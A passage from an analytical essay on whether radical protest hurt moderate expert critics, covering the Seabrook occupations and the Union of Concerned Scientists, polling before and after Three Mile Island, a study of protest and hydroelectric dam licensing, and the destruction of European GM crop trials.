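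Neither side had 90% support. The fence cutters left to form the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook, which needed only 75% for a decision. This gave Clamshell a radical flank of its own, though the coalition's members too called themselves nonviolent. On the eve of the October attempt, coalition member Edgar Bittone promised that nobody would commit violence or destroy property once through the fences (Hershberg, 1979, *Seabrook Protesters Prepare at Site*). Police used tear gas and water cannon on the protesters, clubbed some of them, and made no arrests.

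Downey reports that both organisations had stopped meeting by early 1982. NH Radical History reports that Clamshell lasted longer and describes further civil disobedience later in the decade, when the plant's owners were seeking an operating licence.

### Why an egalitarian movement studied reactors

Clamshell's members believed that industry and government had together forced nuclear power on people who had never agreed to it. They wanted to stop the plants and to be the opposite of the organisations that built them. They therefore had "facilitators" instead of chairs, and at each meeting a "vibes-watcher" kept track of the mood and of whether men were doing all the talking. They favoured solar power and other energy sources that a town could run for itself, and did not oppose technology in general.

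Clamshell studied the technical issues itself, though these beliefs might have led it to distrust technical argument or leave it to others. Soon after the founding, its study committees spent months on reactor accidents, low-level radiation, sabotage, waste disposal and the cost of nuclear power. New local groups usually began by learning the basic facts and figures.

Downey argues that the political case depended on the technical one. If reactors were cheap and safe, building them without asking the neighbours would be high-handed but not the "mortal threat" that the founding statement described. Members could present nuclear power as domination only if its dangers were real and very large. In a society that treats science as the main authority on facts, they had to argue this in scientific terms.

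Studying nuclear power themselves also suited members' egalitarian principles. In its founding statement, Clamshell demanded the right of citizens "to be fully informed" and then to decide for themselves. A member who had spent an evening studying meltdowns could argue with a neighbour without asking anyone to trust a physicist at MIT. Members still relied on experts for the figures, because local study groups did not run their own cooling tests.

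The two groups used technical claims differently. Kendall's rule was never to go beyond the evidence. Clamshell's pamphlets described nearly every worst case that anyone had reported, along with any evidence of industry cover-ups. A worst case can be accurate, but readers who see only worst cases won't learn how likely they are. UCS could also more easily control what it said. In its early years two people could check everything, and even after it had many thousands of paying supporters, its board set policy without asking them to vote. Clamshell's principles ruled out that sort of control.

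Scholars have disagreed about how much ideology contributed to Clamshell's collapse. Steven Barkan argued in 1979 that its troubles came from having too few people willing to protest. In his account, it couldn't seriously disrupt construction, so it had to court the public with mild tactics that frustrated its own members. Downey answered that Clamshell chose mild tactics because it rejected more disruptive ones on principle. He interpreted what members' words and actions meant to them, which makes his account of their reasoning convincing. But this method can't show that a less egalitarian group would have survived, and the breakaway coalition, which dropped much of the egalitarianism, also failed.

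### What the two groups had to do with each other

There is little record of contact between the two groups. The one direct comment comes from Ford, then the director of UCS, in Time's *The Siege of Seabrook*, written just after the 1977 occupation. Ford was "impressed" by the occupiers but thought they were "beating a dead horse" because the industry had already come to a halt. In the quoted remarks, he didn't object to the trespassing or complain that it made critics look bad, though he may have been more worried than he told the reporter.

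The sources contain even less from Clamshell about UCS. Downey's article never mentions UCS, though it quotes an early Clamshell pamphlet which argued that opponents who used the law faced "a stacked regulatory deck". Fifth Estate's *Clamshell Alliance* (1977) reported the group's view that the time for fighting nuclear power in the courts was over. These criticisms applied to UCS, which had spent a year and a half at the kind of hearing Clamshell thought useless, but neither account has Clamshell criticising UCS by name.

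In 1986, Kendall discussed Nader and the Sierra Club with Aaserud, but not Clamshell. He complained about badly informed environmental groups, which may have included Clamshell, but he was explaining why UCS had written an energy policy book by itself, not commenting on protest.

The two groups also made demands that suited different forums. In *Political Legitimacy and the Dynamics of Anti-Nuclear Protest in America*, Williams places UCS among the groups that worked through official institutions and the direct-action groups among those that worked outside them. He argues that those institutions could handle some demands much better than others. A hearing board could consider whether 2,300°F was too hot, but it had no way to consider whether the people of Seabrook should control their own electricity supply.

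Some scientists did join the occupation, including three members of Science for the People, an organisation of politically active scientists. Police arrested all three in 1977, and they wrote about it in *Fighting Nukes at Seabrook* (Judd, Walker and Bove, 1977). Nothing in these accounts suggests that UCS took part or helped to plan the occupation. UCS had also made its name in the core cooling hearings, which ended three years before Clamshell was founded, so reporters and officials had plenty of time to get to know it as a separate group.

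## Whether the Seabrook occupations helped or hurt the expert critics

If the credibility hypothesis is right, the mass arrests at Seabrook should have made UCS's work harder. UCS needed people to trust its reading of the evidence, but after April 1977 the best-known opponents of nuclear power were protesters arrested for occupying a construction site.

The most direct test would be whether donations to the moderates rose or fell, which is the test Haines used on civil rights groups. Polls about reactors are a poorer guide, since someone can distrust a group of critics and still dislike reactors. But two polling firms asked nearly the same question several times a year, so their polls show opinion shortly before and after most of the events at Seabrook.

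### Opinion before and after each occupation

*Nuclear Power and the Public* (Rankin, Melber and colleagues, 1981) collected 228 surveys for the US Department of Energy. The most useful come from Cambridge Reports and Louis Harris, which asked national samples whether they favoured or opposed building more nuclear plants. Each cell gives the percentage in favour, then the percentage opposed.

| Event | Cambridge before | Cambridge after | Harris before | Harris after |
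|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two occupations, August 1976 | 49–33 (July) | 48–31 (October) | 61–22 (July) | no poll until May 1977 |
| Mass arrests, 30 April 1977 | 51–30 (March) | 55–27 (June) | 61–22 (July 1976) | 59–25 (May) |
| Legal rally, June 1978 | 49–30 (March) | 52–29 (September) | 55–25 (March) | 57–31 (August) |
| Three Mile Island accident, 28 March 1979 | 50–32 (March) | 39–44 (June) | 57–31 (August 1978) | 52–42 (April) |
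| Occupation attempt, October 1979 | 46–38 (September) | 45–40 (December) | 50–40 (September) | 42–47 (November) |
| Occupation attempt, May 1980 | 41–42 (March) | 45–39 (June) | 47–46 (April) | 50–40 (June) |

Two surveys of 1,500 people have to differ by about four points before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Support for reactors did not change by that much after the first two occupations. After the mass arrests, the Cambridge poll found more support, which reached 58% by September 1977, the highest since 1974. Harris found no such rise, though its previous poll was ten months old. By March 1978, support in the Cambridge poll was back down to 49%.

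The rise in 1977 is the best polling evidence that the occupations reduced public support for the cause. In Barkan's account, confrontation kept Clamshell's committed members together but put off the public. The legal rally of June 1978 fits this trade-off, since it was popular locally but divided members. Harris also found opposition to reactors six points higher after the rally, but Cambridge found no change.

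The 1977 rise may have had nothing to do with Seabrook. President Carter was promoting a national energy plan that spring, and concern about energy supplies tended to increase support for nuclear power. In one national survey that Rankin and colleagues analysed, people's views on having a plant nearby depended on their beliefs about reactor safety, and almost as much on whether they thought the country needed nuclear power to escape dependence on Arab oil.

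Americans also did not seem to resent the protesters much. In October 1978 Harris asked whether the public was better or worse off because protest groups had delayed building nuclear plants, and 52% said better off while 34% said worse off. Media leaders agreed with the majority by a wide margin, but 62% of regulators thought the public was worse off. The question didn't mention occupations, so some people may have been thinking of lawsuits and hearings. Many also didn't know what delay cost. When Cambridge asked people to suppose that each year of delay would add a dollar to their monthly electricity bill, 40% became more favourable to a shorter licensing process and 15% became less favourable.

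Tom Wellock, a historian at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), thinks the occupations helped the movement. In the Boston Globe's *Legacy of Seabrook nuclear protest debated*, published forty years after the mass arrests, he said that Clamshell "really nationalized consciousness about nuclear power" and inspired similar groups. The three dozen alliances that formed within a year support his claim about similar groups, but the polls give less support to his claim about national consciousness. The share of Cambridge's sample with no opinion on building reactors was about 19% just before the arrests and about 20% in September 1978, so the occupations had not led many undecided people to take a side.

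Two changes between the arrests and the accident do fit Wellock's reading. In October 1978 a Harris poll found for the first time that a clear majority, 56% to 35%, opposed a nuclear plant in their own community, according to Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*. *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty*, a study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, reports that Montana's voters rejected restrictions on new plants by 58% to 42% in 1976 but approved them by 60% to 40% in 1978. But Rankin and colleagues found that acceptance of a plant near home had been falling steadily since the early 1970s, so Seabrook might have hastened the decline but did not start it.

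Kendall recalled in 1986 that opinion had been turning by about 1976, before the mass arrests. This is true of attitudes to local plants but harder to see in the national polls. National support was roughly level through 1976, and all seven states that voted that year on restricting nuclear power rejected the restrictions, most by about two to one. Kendall may have been remembering the communities where UCS worked, or that critics could by then get a question about reactors onto the ballot at all.

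### An industry already in decline

American utilities ordered about forty reactors in 1973 but only four in 1975, the year before Clamshell formed, so the occupations could not have caused the collapse in orders. The drop also makes Ford's remark about "beating a dead horse" look well informed.

Adair (2001), in *The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power*, argues that the nuclear industry's collapse helped cause the protests. When changes in financial and energy markets threatened the industry in the early 1970s, its supporters in business and government defended it. Their defence made clear who held power over energy decisions and gave opponents a visible target and a shared sense of injustice. Adair treats Seabrook as the model case because the defence of the industry was most visible there.

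Piazza and Perretti (2019), in *Firm Behavior and the Evolution of Activism*, offer some statistical evidence that protest can follow an industry's setbacks. They matched 341 anti-nuclear protests reported in the *New York Times* between 1960 and 1995 to American counties, and looked at utilities' earlier decisions on reactors within 100 miles. Each cancelled reactor was associated with 27% more anti-nuclear protest in later years, and each completed one with 14% less. After a completion, protests about other causes rose by about 2%, perhaps because defeated activists took up new issues.

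In 1974 a farmer named Sam Lovejoy sabotaged the weather tower at the site of a proposed nuclear plant in Montague, Massachusetts, and turned himself in with a four-page statement. The utility postponed the plant indefinitely in 1975. Encouraged by this success, Lovejoy and others helped found the Clamshell Alliance, which organized the Seabrook occupations.

Piazza and Perretti think cancellations embolden activists by showing that they can win. Adair emphasises anger at the way officials protected a failing industry. Both could be true, and the statistics can't be used to choose between them, because they cover where protests happened but not what the protesters believed. The 341 protests are also few for a study of about 2,000 counties over 35 years, and utilities did not choose at random which reactors to cancel. Still, cancellations may have encouraged protests, so the fact that both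 became common in the late 1970s doesn't show that protests caused cancellations.

By 2003, utilities had cancelled 124 of the 259 reactors they had ordered, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. The cancelled reactors included the second of two planned at Seabrook. Builders finished the first in 1986, and it began operating in 1990, fourteen years after the construction permit. The main owner, Public Service Company of New Hampshire, went bankrupt in 1988 because of the project's cost.

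Clamshell failed to stop the plant, and the owner lost heavily by building it. It is hard to say how much of that loss the occupiers caused. They never held the site for long, and high interest rates, lawsuits and changing safety rules made reactors expensive across the country, including at sites that were never occupied. But a utility executive who watched Seabrook had one more reason not to order a reactor, whatever the public thought of the occupiers.

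### What Three Mile Island changed

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water because of poor maintenance, faulty equipment and operators' mistakes, and part of its core melted. The governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. Little radiation escaped, but in three months support for new reactors fell by eleven points in the Cambridge poll and opposition rose by twelve. No occupation was followed by a comparable shift in both polls.

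The change partly reversed, but opposition in the Cambridge polls up to June 1981 still averaged about 40%, compared with 30% before the accident. Harris recorded a rise from 26% to 42%. The accident turned some undecided people into opponents, which the arrests at Seabrook had not done.

The accident also makes the later occupations almost impossible to assess. Harris found a sharp fall in support between September and November 1979. The October attempt at Seabrook came in that period, but so did a presidential commission's report on Three Mile Island, published at the end of October, and Resources attributes the fall to the report. After the attempt in May 1980, support rose a little in both polls, as it had in the Cambridge poll in 1977. This rise could have been a backlash or a further recovery from the accident.

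UCS probably gained from the accident. Its best-known work was about reactors losing their cooling water, which had just happened, although UCS had concentrated on losses caused by large pipe breaks. Anyone who had come to doubt UCS because of Clamshell now had a strong reason to reconsider. If the occupations had damaged the critics' credibility, the damage would have been observable for less than two years before the accident obscured it.

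The polls after the accident also indicate that the public was closer to UCS than to the militants. Resources reports that between 67% and 75% of people approved of a temporary halt to new plants until safety questions were answered, much as UCS had demanded in 1971. Only 15% to 20% wanted to close every plant permanently and build no more. A contrast effect could explain this if the militants' demands made UCS's look modest, but people may simply have wanted electricity and preferred it to be safe. Their views were also not firmly held, since only about a quarter objected to new licences when a question promised better safety standards.

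Opposition kept growing in the early 1980s, and by 1983 more than half the public opposed new reactors while about a third supported them. Before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, the Office of Technology Assessment had already reported majority opposition in polls taken since mid-1982, although HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* dates the first majority to after the disaster. The sociologist Eugene Rosa has explained the trend in two ways. In *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, he wrote that Chernobyl turned an ambivalent public firmly against reactors. In IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, he instead connected much of the change to the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe and thought Chernobyl had little effect. The earlier polls fit the second account better, at least on when the majority first appeared. Rosa did not attribute the change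 to the occupations in either account.

### What most experts thought

Most of the relevant experts never joined the critics. *Nuclear Power* (Cohen and Lichter, 1983) reports an October 1980 survey of 274 people who made or influenced American nuclear policy. Among outside experts, such as consultants and scientists at national laboratories, 95% supported nuclear power and 69% wanted to develop it rapidly. A separate survey of energy scientists found almost the same proportions. Of the twelve activist group leaders who replied to the first survey, four wanted to halt development and eight wanted to dismantle the existing plants.

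Cohen and Lichter chose their outside experts for their influence, and some worked for firms that served the nuclear industry, so those experts may have been unusually favourable to nuclear power. But in a random sample of scientists that the Office of Technology Assessment describes, 53% wanted to proceed rapidly with nuclear development, 36% wanted to proceed slowly, and only 10% wanted to halt development or dismantle plants. Wanting to proceed slowly is compatible with many of UCS's complaints about safety, but these results do not amount to a scientific consensus against nuclear power.

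The public moved away from the majority expert view but still respected experts. In a National Science Foundation survey in October 1979, six months after Three Mile Island, people had to choose who was best qualified to settle a dispute over where to build a nuclear plant. The largest group, 40%, chose specialised scientists and engineers, while 32% chose a local referendum.

According to the Office of Technology Assessment, people could trust scientists and still reject what most of them recommended because many people notice that experts disagree and conclude that the technology is not yet safe. Sapolsky explains the fluoridation votes in much the same way. Some opposition to nuclear power had even less to do with the technical argument, since about 40% of Americans believed that a nuclear plant could explode like an atomic bomb, which is physically impossible.

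Like the opponents of fluoridation, the nuclear critics only had to stop something, so a respectable minority of experts was enough, but they had few experts to spare. If the occupations had made a handful of physicists look like cranks, the industry could have claimed that there was no scientific dispute.

The history of the Rasmussen report, the government's main estimate of the chance of a reactor accident, suggests that the Seabrook occupations did not hurt the expert critics. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) and the Sierra Club attacked a draft of the report in 1974. UCS later published a 150-page critique of the final version, and Congress held hearings in June 1976. A review group then judged the method basically sound but the estimates much less certain than the report had implied. In January 1979, twenty months after the mass arrests at Seabrook, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission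 withdrew its endorsement of the numerical estimates in the report's summary.

UCS was one critic among several, and a panel from the American Physical Society may have counted for more. Even so, regulators accepted an important part of the critics' case while Clamshell was at its most famous and before the accident at Three Mile Island. If guilt by association had been strong, it should have hurt the critics here, because they needed other experts to listen to them. In a 1983 poll, the public also rated Ralph Nader as very believable on energy, above the electric utilities' associations and well above those of the nuclear industry. Nader wasn't a scientist and had demanded much more than UCS, so a reputation for radicalism had evidently not destroyed his credibility with the public.

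Defections by insiders may have mattered more to the critics than anything at Seabrook. Harris's lowest figure for support before the accident, 44%, came in April 1976, after three engineers had left General Electric to campaign against nuclear power and an NRC safety engineer had resigned in protest. Cambridge found no dip that month, and Rankin and colleagues suspect that the Harris result was a sampling fluke. But the resignations show that experts were still joining the critics shortly before the occupations began, and no surviving account shows that experts left the critics because of the occupations.

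### UCS's later standing

UCS remained a critic of the industry after Clamshell disappeared, but climate change altered its view of existing plants. In 2018 it warned that natural gas would replace many reactors that closed early. It was willing to accept temporary financial support for unprofitable plants if they met strong safety standards and the aid included consumer protections.

UCS's influence in Congress may since have declined. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Death of Anti-Nuclearism* claims that congressional Democrats no longer seem to take UCS seriously on nuclear power. It points out that Democrats on the main committees had gone more than half a year without calling Ed Lyman, UCS's nuclear specialist, or anyone else from the national environmental groups to testify. They had preferred witnesses from environmental groups that favour the technology. The Breakthrough Institute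 itself campaigns for nuclear power, and half a year without an invitation is thin evidence of a lasting change. But support for nuclear power in Congress is broad. In 2023 the Senate voted 96 to 3 for an amendment to fund nuclear fuel production, although another large environmental group had worked hard to defeat it.

Public opinion has moved in the same direction. Bisconti Research (2026), a polling firm with links to the nuclear industry, found that 77% of Americans favour nuclear energy. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Cognition*, also a work of advocacy, finds that long-term changes in opinion follow worries about energy shortages more than views of the risks.

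The first Breakthrough essay also describes Lyman as a regular Democratic witness "for decades". Because Breakthrough is an opponent, this is good evidence that UCS kept its standing in Washington long after the arrests at Seabrook. The essay attributes the recent shift to climate change, energy shortages and the complacency of a movement used to winning, and does not mention civil disobedience.

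## Protest before expert regulators in US dam licensing, 1987 to 2019

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's retreat on the Rasmussen report was a single decision by one agency. Hydroelectric dams provide a much larger sample of how expert regulators respond to a movement with radicals, because environmental groups have opposed many dams with both written objections and street protests. *The Radical Flank Revisited* (Grandy and Hiatt, 2023) compared 778 licence applications and found that protest strengthened the moderates' objections in some states and weakened them in others, depending on how much freedom the state's regulators had.

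### Why regulators might react differently from voters

Legislators often leave technical decisions to agencies because agencies employ specialists, and because legislators would rather spend their time campaigning than writing detailed rules. They pass a law with broad goals and let the agency work out what it means for a particular river. This freedom to interpret and apply the law is called regulatory discretion.

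The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses hydroelectric plants that the federal government does not own, usually for 30 to 50 years. *Hydropower Licensing* (2020), FERC's public guide, describes the procedure. FERC's staff first hold public meetings to decide which effects of a project need study. Anyone can request a study but must explain its purpose, method and cost. Studies typically take one to two years. After the applicant files a full application, FERC takes written comments, publishes an environmental analysis and makes its decision based on the written record. During this stage, its staff may not discuss the merits of the project off the record with either side. Anyone who has formally intervened can ask for a rehearing and then appeal to a federal court.

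Voters can reject fluoridation after hearing two doctors disagree, and they never have to give a reason. FERC has to address the comments it receives, and its staff can check a claim about dead fish against a study. Protests should therefore have little effect on how it settles factual questions, but they may matter more when it weighs electricity against salmon, because no study can establish how much a salmon run is worth.

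Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, a state also has to certify that a new plant meets its water quality standards before FERC can license it. State regulators can delay a project by withholding the certificate, or attach conditions that FERC must include in the licence. California and New York use this power to add their own requirements, while Kansas and Indiana have laws that prevent their regulators from going beyond the federal rules.

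### The applications and the protests

Grandy and Hiatt used FERC's records of license applications from 1987 to 2019. This period began just after a new law had given environmental concerns more weight in licensing. The 574 applicants ranged from multinational corporations to individuals with small projects. FERC licensed 88% of the projects, 5% were withdrawn or rejected, and 7% were still pending when the study ended.

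Because regulators refused so few applications, Grandy and Hiatt mainly studied how long approval took. The average wait was 1,695 days, or more than four and a half years, and some applicants waited over 20 years. Delay costs an applicant money, but it is a smaller victory for activists than a refusal, especially when the dam already exists and the owner only wants to renew the licence. Only about a fifth of the yearly observations in the data concern first licences.

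The study treats street protests as radical tactics and environmental activists' formal objections as moderate ones. "Protest" here means a street protest, though FERC's official notices also use the word for a kind of written filing. Grandy and Hiatt found the protests in newspaper databases and the objections in FERC's files. The opponents included large organisations such as American Rivers, Trout Unlimited and the Audubon Society, and many small groups devoted to a local river. They argued that the plants block migrating fish, kill fish in the turbines and damage riverbanks.

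The protesters usually asked for more than the objectors did. In 2016 protesters wanted regulators to "breach the dams" that interfered with salmon spawning, while one objector asked only, in a formal comment, that a new licence protect the river's other values. The study therefore can't separate the effects of radical tactics from those of radical demands, unlike the experiments by Simpson, Willer and Feinberg.

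About 16% of the applications faced a protest at some point, and 12% faced both a protest and a formal objection. An application counted as protested if newspapers had reported a protest against any plant on the same waterway in the previous three years. A march against one dam could therefore count as a protest against another many miles downstream, even though the regulators reviewing the second dam may never have heard of the march. Errors like this usually make a real effect look smaller than it is.

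Grandy and Hiatt also read the press releases and objections and found no sign that the groups filing objections were coordinating the protests. If those groups had been, the study would have measured one group's strategy rather than the effect of radicals on moderates.

### How the study measures discretion

Regulators' discretion is hard to observe, so Grandy and Hiatt estimated it using an index of state property-rights laws. These laws make agencies consider whether a rule would be a "taking", which would deprive an owner of any economically reasonable use of the property. The index covers 20 such laws and gives more weight to the severe ones. Grandy and Hiatt assume that regulators have less discretion in states with more of these laws.

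This is an indirect measure. The Environmental Law Institute's *State Constraints* (2013) surveyed all fifty states and found that 22 had property protections of this kind and that the statutes rarely mention water quality. They can still discourage an agency from protecting a river. Some require it to compensate owners, which it generally can't afford, and others require it to assess effects on property before it acts.

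The institute also counted 28 states with laws that prevent or discourage agencies from regulating water more strictly than federal law does. Thirty-six states had these laws, property-rights laws, or both, and 14 of them had only the first kind. An index of property-rights laws alone would make regulators in those 14 states look freer than they are.

Grandy and Hiatt therefore tried a second measure, the number of state agencies involved in licensing, which ranged from one to seven. They reasoned that each agency has less discretion when it shares the decision with others. The results followed the same pattern, which is reassuring because the two measures are so different. However, the number of agencies may indicate how easily they can blame one another more than how much discretion each one has.

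### What happened to the waiting times

To compare states, Grandy and Hiatt split the applications at the median level of discretion. Their model predicts the logarithm of the waiting time, so a coefficient of *b* multiplies the expected wait by *e*^*b*. In high-discretion states, the coefficient for facing both tactics was 0.641, which means a wait about 90% longer (*e*^0.641 ≈ 1.90). The ranges in the last column follow from the standard errors in *The Radical Flank Revisited*.

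| Applications | Coefficient for facing both tactics | Change in the wait | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states | 0.286 | 33% longer | 23% shorter to 130% longer |
| High discretion (592) | 0.641 | 90% longer, or 1,526 days | 25% to 189% longer |
| Low discretion (187) | −0.401 | 33% shorter, or 560 days | 4% to 53% shorter |

The effect of radicals appears only when the analysis accounts for discretion. The first row, which does not, shows no clear effect. In a further model that used all the applications and treated discretion as a continuous scale, the delay again grew as discretion rose.

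The low-discretion result is the less certain of the two, ranging from almost no effect to halving the wait. If the 12% of applications that faced both tactics were spread evenly, this estimate would depend on only about 22 applications, compared with about 71 for the high-discretion states.

The models include the numbers of protests and objections as separate variables, so the percentages measure only what the combination adds. In low-discretion states, formal objections by themselves lengthened the wait. The 33% means that protest cancelled some of the expected delay, so a company facing both protesters and objectors did not necessarily get its licence sooner than one that nobody opposed. Grandy and Hiatt also made a simpler comparison, using only applications that had drawn formal objections, and found much the same differences for those that also faced protests.

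Where regulators had high discretion, objections alone had no clear effect. Simpson and Grandy (2024) explain in *The Business and Politics of Radical Protest* that regulators with more flexibility could more easily ignore objections. In low-discretion states, the law required regulators to consider objections, so moderates had some influence without help from radicals and had more to lose.

Protest may not have caused all of the delay in high-discretion states. A badly designed dam may attract protesters and also take longer to license, and a slow application gives people more years to organise a march. But neither explanation accounts for the opposite result in low-discretion states. The models also controlled for the governor's party and for how a state's members of Congress voted on the environment, and a separate analysis that removed stable differences between states gave consistent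 results.

However, Grandy and Hiatt suggest that a march looks less radical where marches are common. If protests were rarer in states with strong property-rights laws, regulators there might have reacted to how unusual the protests were, and discretion would explain little of their reaction.

### Why regulators might concede

Grandy and Hiatt's explanation is that regulators with discretion have to answer for their decisions. When the Federal Communications Commission was considering looser rules for internet providers, activists pointed to its chairman's ties to lobbyists and accused the commissioners of favouring the industry. Such accusations threaten an agency's reputation for competence and independence, which its staff value highly. Radicals typically demand more than the agency can offer, but it can give moderates something and hope that this ends the protests. Moderates then benefit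 from officials' wish to end a crisis, as they may have in the 1960s.

Regulators with little discretion can reply that they are only applying the law and that critics should complain to the legislature. Agencies can also use other groups as a shield, as the US Department of Agriculture used farmers' associations when it approved genetically modified crops amid protests. Legislators may use the radicals to discredit the whole movement, as American politicians did when opponents of abortion burned down clinics. Moderate anti-abortion groups suffered as a result.

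This better explains why protest might fail in low-discretion states than why it would shorten the wait. Legislators do not rule on individual licences. If the law obliges a regulator to consider an objection from Trout Unlimited, a senator's low opinion of protesters shouldn't remove that obligation. Grandy and Hiatt themselves point out that the absence of a positive flank effect does not imply a negative one.

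The evidence for concessions is also indirect, because the study measured when regulators issued a licence, not what conditions it contained. Agreeing to require a fish ladder would delay a licence, but so would rejecting every objection and writing a decision that could survive an appeal. In exploratory work, Grandy and Hiatt found that companies that addressed the concerns of regulators and moderates early suffered less from the combined tactics. This fits their account, but settling disputes early also leaves regulators with fewer objections to answer.

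Scholars of public administration, among them Carpenter and Krause (2011) in *Reputation and Public Administration*, have studied agencies' concern for their reputations more generally. *Reputation and bureaucratic politics* (Rimkutė 2022), a review of this research, describes four things an agency may want a reputation for: technical skill, getting results, following proper procedure and protecting the public. An agency's audiences, including politicians, companies, scientists and the general public, don't all care about the same ones. Protesters mostly accuse an agency of failing to protect the public. If it gives in to them, scientists may think less of its technical judgement.

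An agency that cares about its reputation may defend itself when criticised. During the European dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate, critics accused regulators of relying on bad science. The director of the European Food Safety Authority publicly defended the agency's assessment and called the accusations part of "an orchestrated campaign". Officials at the European Chemicals Agency published more information than usual and answered a great many press questions. Rimkutė finds that risk regulators under attack often emphasise the technical nature of their work.

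The difference may lie in what each agency could concede. A licensing agency can require a fish ladder without admitting that its analysis was wrong, because it is balancing fish against electricity. An agency that must decide whether a chemical causes cancer has no similar compromise to offer. If so, protest should help moderates more when they ask a regulator for conditions or delay than when they ask it to change a scientific finding.

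Hiatt and Grandy (2023), in *Regulatory Discretion Fosters Clean Tech*, suggest that elected officials consider how active protesters are in their state when deciding how much discretion to give regulators. Their longer paper also advises activists to suit their tactics to the state. Moderates may find this hard, because they can't necessarily call off a protest that somebody else has organised.

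### What this implies for the credibility hypothesis

In high-discretion states, expert regulators did not punish moderates for the radicals' behaviour, and may even have rewarded them. One reason could be that regulators, unlike most of the public, can check experts' claims themselves. Their staff can judge the methods of a fisheries study, and the study stays in the record regardless of any protests. A technical cause that can present its case to regulators depends less on the public's trust.

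The low-discretion result looks more like the spillover that the credibility hypothesis predicts, since protest made formal objections less effective. But Grandy and Hiatt attribute it to where regulators and politicians put the blame. They did not measure trust in experts, so their study cannot show whether regulators in those states thought less of the biologists who opposed a dam.

The protests were also mild compared with the occupations at Seabrook. A lawful march is radical only compared with a written objection, and the study did not separate marches from more disruptive protests. Regulators who make concessions after a march might refuse to make them after sabotage, for fear of seeming to reward it. Dams are also less technical than reactors in one respect, because an angler can notice without a biologist's help that the salmon have stopped coming.

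Research on nuclear power partly makes up for that last weakness. Fremeth, Holburn and Piazza (2022), in *Activist Protest Spillovers into the Regulatory Domain*, studied the financial returns that regulators allowed American electric utilities to earn on their assets. Regulators allowed a utility lower returns after anti-nuclear protests against it, although the protesters were trying to stop reactors and had not asked for lower returns. The effect was stronger where the regulators were ideologically sympathetic and politicians shared the activists' goals. Fremeth and colleagues suggest that protest makes regulators examine a company more closely and judge it more harshly. They did not test the radical flank effect, because they did not study whether protest helped or hurt moderates such as the Union of Concerned Scientists. But their study shows that protest over a highly technical issue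 can turn expert regulators against the company and not only against the protesters.

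## Destroyed field trials and the fight over genetically modified crops

Opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops have kept nearly all of these crops out of European fields, although most relevant scientists disagree with the opponents. A GM crop carries genes that scientists have added or altered in a laboratory, for example so that maize makes a protein that kills caterpillars or soya survives a weedkiller. From the late 1990s, the movement's radicals destroyed field trials of these crops, while its moderates went to court, lobbied governments and put pressure on supermarkets. The movement is the clearest example of a consensus-opposing movement with a radical flank, though some organisations, especially Greenpeace, used both kinds of tactics.

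### What scientists say and what opponents dispute

In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that food from the GM crops then on sale was less safe than other food. *The GMO case in France* (Kuntz, 2014) reports that the French Academy of Sciences concluded in 2002 that scientific criteria alone were enough to dismiss most of the criticism. In Pew surveys published in 2015, 88% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science thought GM food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of American adults. These judgements apply to crops that regulators have assessed and don't guarantee that every future crop will be harmless.

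About 300 dissenting scientists endorsed a statement that there is no consensus on the safety of GM crops, partly because animal feeding studies had reached conflicting results. The best-known dissenter is the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini, who reported in 2012 that rats fed GM maize had developed tumours. The journal retracted his paper in 2013 because the results were inconclusive, and another journal republished it in 2014.

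Many objections to genetically modified crops have little to do with safety, so a person can believe everything the experts say about it and still object, as with compulsory fluoridation. Bruno Rebelle of Greenpeace told a French public debate in 2002, "We are not afraid of GMOs," but said they belonged to a kind of society his organisation did not want. Dominique Voynet, France's environment minister and a member of the Green party, told a parliamentary inquiry that the main problem was neither health nor the environment. She worried that farmers would lose their independence to large food companies.

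### How activists destroyed the trials

*Tactics, Traditions, and Opportunities* (Doherty and Hayes, 2012) compared the British and French campaigns. British activists mostly worked secretly at night, while the French usually acted in the open and presented themselves as responsible citizens. At one French site, people began cutting down GM oilseed rape at 11.45 am in front of journalists and had left by lunchtime, according to GRAIN, an organisation that supports small farmers. Police later arrested nine of them, including José Bové, spokesman of the Confédération Paysanne, a left-wing farmers' union.

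The counts for Britain and France come from Doherty and Hayes. The German figure comes from the country's plant breeders' association, as reported in *Field Trials Destroyed in Germany*, a newsletter item from ISAAA, which promotes GM crops.

| Country | Period | Trials damaged or destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Up to the end of 1998 | 40 small trials |
| Britain | 1999 | 70 more small trials |
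| Britain | 1999 to 2003 | 91 of 476 farm-scale trials, by the activists' own count |
| France | Summer 2003 | About half of all trials, by scientists' estimate |
| France | 2004 to 2007 | About half of all trials each year |
| Germany | 2009 | About half of all trials |

These numbers are rough, and both sides had reason to inflate them. For France in the summer of 2003, Kuntz counts 25 destroyed trials, while Times Higher Education's *French researchers call for an end to GM crop sabotage* (2003) reported 19.

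Much of the destruction hit public research. ISAAA's *GM Research Vandalized in Europe* (2010) reports that Kuntz had by then listed more than 70 attacks on academic or government research in four countries, and that most of the targets were field tests designed to assess safety. The oilseed rape that Bové's group cut down was being grown to test whether its genes would spread to related plants, a danger that opponents had raised. Some attackers went well beyond civil disobedience. In July 2011, masked people used bats and pepper spray on guards at German trial sites.

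Few moderates disowned the radicals, and mainstream environmental groups in Europe kept their ties with people who destroyed crops. Greenpeace's British director, the former government minister Peter Melchett, led 27 others into a field of GM maize in Norfolk in 1999. A jury acquitted all 28 of criminal damage the next year. Doherty and Hayes found that the campaigns won support from politicians and newspapers that did not usually sympathise with sabotage. Because moderates made so little effort to distance themselves from the radicals, guilt by association should have hurt them here if it hurt moderates anywhere.

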